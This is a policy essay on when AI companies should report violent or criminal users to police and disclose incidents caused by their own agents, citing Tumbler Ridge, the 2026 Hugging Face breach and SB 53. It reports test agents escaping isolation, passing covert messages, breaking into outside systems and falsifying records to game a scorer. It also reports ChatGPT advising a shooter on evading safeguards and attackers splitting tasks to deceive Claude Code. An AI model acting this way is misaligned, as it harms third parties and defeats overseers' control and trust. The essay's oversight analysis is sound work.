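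Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI defended its high threshold for contacting police partly by saying that officers arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

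After the shooting, OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) information about the account. Once the police released the killer's name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It reported that account to the police too.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. The company no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it considers a referral, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. In the letter, O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds, and referrals to local support for users in distress.

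The old threshold failed because it required imminent danger. The attack was eight months away, so a reviewer applying the rule correctly might well have decided against a referral. People can plan an attack for months, and they may say the most revealing things well before they choose a date. Banning the account also took away OpenAI's best way to see what she was doing, at least until she opened her second account.

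O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so some of it may have come before the shooting. Her letter doesn't mention any search through the accounts that OpenAI had banned for violence under the old rule. A company that loosens its threshold should re-examine recent bans of that kind, since the new rule is meant to catch those users.

It is less certain that a referral would have prevented the killings. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit against OpenAI that a single call to the RCMP could have done so. But the police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar over her mental health, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. A referral might have led to one more inconclusive visit. It might also have finally made officers look for guns, because the police knew her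 history but only OpenAI knew what she had typed.

### What Canada and OpenAI have done since

BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon responded to the letter by saying he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out its promises. In April OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which lists referral to the police as one of the company's responses to possible violence.

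On 10 June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to be open about when they report users who intend to hurt themselves or someone else (Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026)). The bill also provides for crisis intervention protocols (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules.

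Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* explains that the bill would not give companies a general duty to search for harmful content. It covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting human relationship, if they have enough users or the government designates them. Penalties could reach the greater of C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, and more for offences. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement that the justice minister tabled in October, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights that the bill affects.

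Canadian officials have had less success getting the conversations. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June, and in September ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has challenged that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner is also examining whether the chatbot's answers could have influenced the killer's behaviour.

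Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also asked for the conversations and OpenAI refused. She announced on 21 September that the province had sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral and its leaders overruled them. No court has tested this claim. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

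Some of the conversations became public anyway, through reports in the magazine Mother Jones in September and November. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) summarises them. ChatGPT reportedly discussed using a shotgun in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid setting off its safeguards. If these exchanges took place before the ban, OpenAI's reviewers may have had much stronger evidence than the letter suggests. If they took place later, OpenAI's monitoring missed them. In either case, the model's answers were a separate failure that a better referral rule would not have prevented.

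Sharma's party has since lost a provincial election. In November she called on the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to confirm that his government would continue the lawsuit.

### Ninety real plans and 10,000 false alarms

A company has to find warning signs among the accounts of all its users, which is harder than seeing them in one account after a killing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning violence, and that an automated detector flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. This detector is probably better than any real one.

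It would flag 90 people who are planning violence and about 10,000 who aren't:

100 × 0.9 = 90

99,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 10,000

If the company sent every flagged user's name to the police, officers would have to investigate about 112 people to find one real plan, and would probably stop taking the reports seriously.

Human reviewers can improve this a great deal. If they keep 80% of the real cases and clear 99% of the innocent users, the company would refer 72 dangerous people and 100 innocent ones. But if the company told them to refer only credible and imminent plans, they might keep 30% of the real cases and clear 99.9% of the innocent users.

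| Who gets referred | People planning violence | Innocent people | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the detector flags | 90 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Those left after human review | 72 | 100 | 28 |
| Those left after review with a stricter threshold | 27 | 10 | 73 |

The stricter threshold spares 90 innocent people a police inquiry but misses 45 more people who are planning violence. Whether police should investigate two innocent people for each additional planner they find depends on how they investigate. Most people would accept that ratio if an officer first telephones or checks existing records, but it is much harder to justify if armed officers break down the door.

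Even if nobody gets referred to the police, staff would read the private conversations of 10,000 innocent people, which would take about 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. The company could reduce this by setting the detector to flag fewer people. If it flagged only 50 of the planners and 0.001% of everybody else, staff would read the conversations of about 1,000 innocent people, but they would miss the other 50 planners.

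Real reviewers also struggle with fiction and research. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist working out a murder from somebody planning one. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* reports his view that a company can identify a credible threat only from patterns over several sessions. Looking for those patterns would help reviewers decide better, but they would have to read more of each person's conversations, and the company would have to keep them longer.

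Anthropic's ban figures show that ordinary enforcement produces many mistakes. In the first half of 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one in ten of those appealed. The figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't give an error rate for threats of violence. Banned users know about the decision and can appeal, but someone a company reports to the police may never find out.

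### When the crime has already left traces

A company often has firmer evidence when a user is attacking computers. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state was using the agent to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and had split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. In November Anthropic reported that a few of the break-ins had succeeded, and estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work.

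Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some security researchers complained that the public report lacked technical details that defenders could check. But the organisations Anthropic warned could search their own logs for signs of the attack, so they didn't have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the user intended.

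Deciding whether to involve the authorities is much easier in a hacking case than in a case like Tumbler Ridge. The company can wait for commands aimed at somebody's network instead of trying to predict what a person will do, and a false alarm only wastes some of the supposed victim's time. Police can rarely arrest a foreign government's hackers, so telling the authorities is useful mainly because they can warn other targets.

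Companies can also take criminals to court themselves. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using access keys stolen from customers to get into its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. It also accused them of reselling that access with tools for getting past the safeguards. Buyers used this access to make harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation.

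In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals to US and foreign authorities. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

A civil suit let Microsoft act without waiting for a prosecutor, and a judge had to approve the seizure. It also needed less proof than a criminal case would. But a lawsuit can't put anybody in prison. It suits a case in which the company is itself a victim, but it wouldn't stop a user who is planning to shoot somebody.

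Fraud falls between these cases. In February 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts of romance scammers and people who posed as law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). They used ChatGPT along with other tools, such as social media accounts. Banks and police are more likely than OpenAI to know who lost money, so a referral is most useful if it includes details that investigators can match to victims' complaints, such as the name of a fake law firm.

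### The Justice Department's task force

In the US, a company that reports a serious crime will usually deal with the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department. On 5 November 2026 the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its criminal and civil work on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Attorney General Todd Blanche had set up the task force in a memorandum of 13 October. It is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, a separate, wider government body that President Trump's executive order of 29 September called for.

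According to National Law Review, the memorandum gives the task force six kinds of work:

- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI
- preventing different offices from interfering with each other's investigations
- recommending which kinds of misuse prosecutors should treat as priorities
- dealing with the Super Intelligence Force and other agencies
- taking over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinating the civil lawsuits that the department brings
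- writing guidance on prosecutions and on companies' compliance, and advising on new laws

According to ExecutiveGov, the task force includes the FBI and the Justice Department's criminal, civil, antitrust and national security divisions. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to the public. The memorandum doesn't appear to require the task force's approval, but the extra step could still slow investigations, according to National Law Review. It would also give companies' lawyers someone else in the department to approach.

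The arrangement could help with a case like the espionage campaign, where victims in several states might otherwise report to different prosecutors. None of the six tasks creates a duty to report users or a special channel for referrals.

The task force may also investigate AI companies. It covers misuse by "individual or corporate actors", and on 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's chairs, said that companies should limit what their agents are allowed to do, monitor the effects as they happen and welcome independent testing. A company that reports a user's crime may be giving prosecutors evidence about its own safeguards, which may make its lawyers hesitate. But a company that kept quiet about a known crime could look worse later.

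### How readily should companies report?

The best argument for wider referral is that a company holds only part of the evidence. It can't check whether a user owns a gun, has threatened a classmate or has a history of violence, but the police often can. If the company must establish a credible plan by itself before referring a user, it will exclude cases that the police would find alarming after checking their records.

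Supporters often compare AI companies with therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, objects that therapists are licensed and trained to judge threats, while AI companies lack that expertise and professional accountability. Bryan Choi of the University of Colorado Boulder adds that under current law a chatbot doesn't have a therapist's "special relationship" with a patient, so it's hard to hold its maker liable for failing to warn anyone. TechCentral.ie reports both views.

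The facts of *Tarasoff* also show that a company making a referral to the police still depends on officers who know how to assess it. The therapist warned the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later the patient killed her.

Privacy advocates worry that wider reporting would harm users who pose no threat. People discuss illness, anger and suicidal thoughts with chatbots, and some will stop if they think the police may read what they write. Sharma warns that biased training data could lead monitoring systems to flag minority groups more often. A referral could then bring armed police to the home of someone who has committed no crime and had no chance to explain.

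Owen and Hayes (2026), of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy, advised Canadian ministers against making compulsory reporting the main response to Tumbler Ridge. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, they argue that a reporting duty would make companies monitor private conversations on a large scale, and would take effect only when harm was already close. They want a regulator to examine how companies design their chatbots and when they call the police, and they want companies to publish their plans for reducing risks. They accept OpenAI's point that unnecessary police visits can hurt young people, but don't think a company should decide alone when to call them.

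Their approach is better than a general duty to report. A company facing a fine for every missed threat would protect itself by referring far too many people, and the police would soon have something like the first row of the table. But a regulator should expect companies to refer a credible plan even if it has no date. OpenAI's old rule excluded such plans, and there is little reason to go back to it.

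Publishing a threshold for police referrals could help a few people evade it. A company can avoid most of that risk by explaining the kinds of evidence its reviewers consider without revealing which words trigger the detector. It could also require two trained reviewers to agree on each referral except in an emergency, send the police only the relevant conversations, and tell the user afterwards when that is safe. OpenAI already promises to notify users when a government demands their data, so it could apply a similar rule to its own referrals.

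Companies should also publish how many users they refer in each country and, where the police will tell them, how many cases turned out to be real. An independent reviewer could read a sample of the referrals and a sample of the cases in which staff decided not to call the police. Without the second sample, nobody outside the company would learn about a decision like OpenAI's in June 2025 until after an attack.

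## Who must be told when an AI system causes a security incident, and how soon?

AI companies refer violent users to the police, but in 2026 several also had to decide whom to tell about incidents caused by their own software. During tests, their AI agents got out of the computers meant to contain them and broke into other organisations' systems. The companies first had to discover the incidents, and in the best-documented case discovery took much longer than telling people.

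### The attack on Hugging Face, day by day

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store that ran on JFrog's Artifactory software.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two early alarms. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. Staff found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After a second alarm on 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests the next day. The agents then got out through a different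 flaw in the same product.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 | They break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 | A new alarm goes off at OpenAI |
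| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 | Reuters reports that the White House has had a briefing |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded actions by an "autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not yet know whose system it was. Its staff first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of attack commands. The staff then used a model with downloadable weights instead. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

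On 20 July, OpenAI learned of its own role almost by accident, when its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already cancelled two while dealing with the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes these details from the account OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

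By OpenAI's dates, the company identified the agents as the attackers 12 days after they escaped and nine days after the break-in began. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. A rule that only set a deadline for sending the notice would have saved very little time. Acting on the alarm of 27 June might have prevented the attack.

One of those dates is in dispute. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* repeats a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI realised on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its notice, that its agent was responsible. If so, OpenAI waited five days to tell the public, and its customer enquiry of 17 July was less innocent than it looks. OpenAI's version is more detailed, and Hugging Face could contradict much of it if it were false, but it comes from the company whose conduct is in question.

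Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch, according to the same report. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed, but did not give the date of the briefing. European Commission officials said that OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public, according to The Financial Express.

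Other people affected by the attack waited longer. On 28 July, eight days after identifying its agents, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying the services' owners.

Many officials had to rely on the news. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking for a briefing. Three days later, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop tests of this kind until it could show they were safe. Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, cites "public reporting" as the source of its facts.

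### What the August reports cover

On 26 August OpenAI published its own 37-page account, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was blunter, saying the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

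The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

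Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work, and they practised falsifying those records. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained a false entry, though all the false entries they found were small experiments.

The investigation also corrected OpenAI's first public explanation. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models broke in to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had also described the main model as "pre-release", but said a week later that it had never planned to release it. Neither mistake would have stopped a victim from cancelling its passwords, so a company should send a warning before it fully understands the incident and correct any errors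 later.

During their six days at OpenAI, the three investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' actions, including the models' unedited reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had cut off access to.

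OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the work. The agreement excluded events after 13 July and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

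That cut-off excludes the whole period when OpenAI discovered its role and began telling people. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI knew on 16 or 20 July. An investigator judging the notification would need the company's alarm records, its staff messages and the times of its calls to victims and officials. Those records are much less commercially sensitive than a model's reasoning, though a company's lawyers may disagree.

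### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained access to a system belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary inquiry is now examining the case.

The government heard 84 days after the access. Without an exact date in August, the rest of the delay can only be given as a range:

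| Stage | If OpenAI discovered it on 1 August | If OpenAI discovered it on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Access to discovery | 44 days | 74 days |
| Discovery to notice | 40 days | 10 days |
| Total | 84 days | 84 days |

Most of the delay came before discovery in either case. But even counting from the date most favourable to OpenAI, it took ten days to tell the government, whereas it had told Hugging Face within hours. OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what its agents had reached, but it could have said it was still checking, as it did when it published preliminary findings in July.

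Being told matters much more to a victim that hasn't noticed a break-in than to one that has, such as Hugging Face, which was already repairing its systems when OpenAI called. An unaware victim can't close the gap or look for a second intruder, and its evidence may be disappearing. If it keeps access logs for 90 days, a warning on day 84 leaves six days to save the records from the day of the break-in.

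The inquiry could usefully establish the date in August and what OpenAI's staff did between then and 10 September. It could also ask whether Australian officials had seen any sign of the access themselves. If they had but did not know whom to ask, a contact point at each large AI company would help as much as a deadline.

### When the tester is the source

Other companies had similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured hacking tests. The earliest of these tests took place in April, at least three months before the public heard about them. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a breakout at about the same time. Google has also disclosed an incident involving its agents.

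Outside testers can cause security incidents as well as find flaws. Irregular, a security firm that AI developers hire to run hacking tests, had a role in some of this year's break-ins. In UK AISI's tests, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had given the agents internet access, so it was partly responsible.

Notification is more complicated when a developer hires an outside tester. The testing firm may control the computers and hold the logs, while the developer knows the model and can see its requests. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network, the tester might expect the developer to notify the hospital, and the developer might not know about the break-in. Before the test, they should agree who will watch the network, who can stop the run and who will warn a victim. The safest arrangement is for whoever notices first to warn the victim,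 even if the victim is then told twice.

Testers sometimes have good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, but less reason to connect that model to the real internet. If a test needs internet access, a person should monitor it live, because an agent that takes thousands of actions over a weekend can do a lot of damage before anyone reads the log on Monday.

### What the law requires

Most laws on AI incidents apply to the company that develops a model or sells a product, and generally place no separate duty on a firm that only tests one. The main American and European rules differ in what counts as an incident and how quickly a company must report it.

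| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": certain events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some kinds of deception by a model | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
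| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
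| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The same incidents, with serious cybersecurity breaches named specifically | The same authorities | First report in 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | August 2025, for companies that sign |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability in a product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | A national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller notice in 72, with a final report later | 11 September 2026 |

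SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarises such a risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An AI agent could steal every patient record in a large hospital without meeting either condition.

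The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. The committee's analysis says that developers must report within 15 days of the incident, but the text of the law, as reproduced by CounselStack, counts from when the developer discovers it. A company that monitors its agents poorly may discover an incident later and therefore have more time to report it. California partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using models internally and to send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

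The EU AI Act leaves the company to decide what "undue delay" means, but the code of practice sets deadlines that run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The code also asks for updates and a final report, which suits incidents that take more than a week to understand. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission has published a reporting template and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A company's lawyers may still worry, because that assurance doesn't stop a victim from suing.

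### Would these rules have covered Hugging Face?

California officials decided that SB 53 did not require the attack to be reported. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

The best argument against Snow's view relies on evidence published after he spoke. On 26 August Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had practised falsifying their own records. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not this kind of deception. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer to pass a test, and the falsified entries were small, so it is debatable whether the falsification showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it "seems far from clear"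 whether the attack triggered mandatory reporting under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report the incident, 15 days after it says it identified its agents. It went public two weeks before that deadline. New York's law would have required a report by 23 July, but it doesn't take effect until January and has much the same threshold as SB 53.

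The EU's AI Act is the rule most likely to have bound OpenAI. The company has signed the code of practice, which treats a serious cyberattack as an incident even if nobody is injured. Counting from 20 July, its first report would have been due on 25 July. OpenAI spoke to the Commission early, which suggests that it could have met this deadline, but the rules require a written report.

There is some doubt about whether the Act applies even here, because its duties cover models on the EU market and most of the agents used an internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the attack but was on sale, so its involvement gives the Commission a firmer basis for requesting a report. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Commission could not use its enforcement powers over such models until 2 August, so in July it could not have fined OpenAI for reporting late.

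The Cyber Resilience Act would mainly have applied to JFrog, as the maker of Artifactory. Its reporting rules took effect two months too late for this attack, but they could have helped. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July. Had the rules been in force, and had JFrog known that agents were exploiting the flaw, it would have had to warn the authorities by 7 July, the day before the agents got out through another flaw in the same product. However, the Act defines exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and lawyers could argue over whether that includes an agent in a test run by its own developer.

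None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face, because they require reports to regulators, who may not pass the information on. Data protection laws usually put the duty to report a breach on the organisation that held the data, which can't report a breach it doesn't know about. The same gap affects Medicare. OpenAI's delay of at least ten days after discovery was at least twice what the EU code allows for a first report on a cybersecurity breach, but that report would have gone to the EU rather than the Australian government.

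Another case shows how hard it is to check whether a company reported on time. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but a spokesperson would not say when. The Commission could publish the dates of discovery and filing without helping attackers.

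OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. The most useful change would be to add any break-in by a developer's own agents to the law's list of incidents, even if nobody is injured. The law should also require the developer to warn the victim within a day or two of linking the break-in to its agents. A short message with the dates, the accounts involved and a person to call would be enough at first.

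### The Super Intelligence Force's review

The US has no general federal law that requires AI companies to report security incidents caused by their systems. Under its charter, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is reportedly considering whether companies should have a legal duty to notify the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force will also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend improvements, including some that agencies could make with their existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

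The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work that ends on about 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and a vice chair of the task force, will build a system for companies to warn the government early. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

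The warning followed news of another incident. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. On 17 October Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, cited the case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* also reports that he considers a company responsible if its product hacks a website. For now the government relies partly on promises companies made in a voluntary accord in September. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the task force has no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

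AI companies will want the kind of legal protection that the task force has discussed for infrastructure operators, and there is a good case for barring regulators from using a company's first warning as evidence of fault if the company gave it promptly. The protection should not cover the break-in itself, or a company could escape responsibility for careless testing by reporting the break-in quickly.

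Michael's system will also need a way to tell serious events from routine ones. If companies had to report every jailbreak, officials would receive too many minor cases, since public contests alone produce tens of thousands of successful attacks. Unauthorised access to a real organisation's computers is a much clearer trigger. It would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, and a company could apply it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

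## Can a partner also act as a check?

The officials who would receive those warnings have other dealings with the companies that send them. The Super Intelligence Force includes the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief, according to AP (2026). A company that reports a break-in to this group is therefore also informing the Pentagon, which buys AI, and the FTC, which could take the company to court.

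The executive order of June 2026 creates a similar conflict. It invites developers to show the government their unreleased models and also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. Outside auditors have a simpler conflict, since many are paid by the companies they examine and want more work from them.

### Cooperation or legal duties

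Vice President JD Vance said on 29 September that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. President Trump had said in May that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to make the US lose its lead over China. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will share less if a warning can trigger a legal duty.

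Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI had only a voluntary agreement with the government testers who hijacked ChatGPT Agent, and it fixed the problem within one business day. It also switched off individual safeguards when UK AISI's testers asked, and that kind of cooperation would be hard to require by statute.

Supporters of binding rules worry about companies that would rather not cooperate. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, argued that without such rules a few companies could evade accountability and leave ordinary people to bear the consequences, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that nobody should expect the industry to "grade its own homework".

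People who doubt that a partner can act as a check also have evidence. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before its release, and it chose a firm it already did business with as its first embedded evaluator. After OpenAI discovered the Medicare access, it took at least ten days to tell the Australian government.

Companies can also influence the terms of a voluntary arrangement before it starts. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing of an earlier draft in May after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others. The final order gave the government less time with new models. But companies also lobby over binding laws. Illinois lawmakers changed their bill partly to meet Anthropic's concerns, according to the Daily Herald, and delayed its required audits until 2028.

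### Three kinds of audit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, California's auditor laws and Illinois's audit law all rely on an outsider to check a company's work, but they put very different pressure on the company.

| | White House Accord | California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Who it covers | The six companies that signed | People who audit whether AI systems comply with state law | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year and models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train |
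| Must a company have an audit? | It has promised to | No | Yes, every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Who picks the auditor? | The company | The company, from registered auditors | The company, within rules on independence and expertise |
| What the public learns | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Who the registered auditors are | At least a summary of the audit |
| Who enforces it | Nobody | A state agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million at first and $3 million later |

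Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Each promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each will also bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also sets no common testing method.

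CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed, on 3 December, to hire an auditor by the end of the month and adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against. Still, the dates make the accord easier to check, because from 1 January anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name.

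The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it might treat a broken promise as deception. But it would struggle to prove its case because the accord promises only "robust" controls. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A law might help the companies too, since they have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

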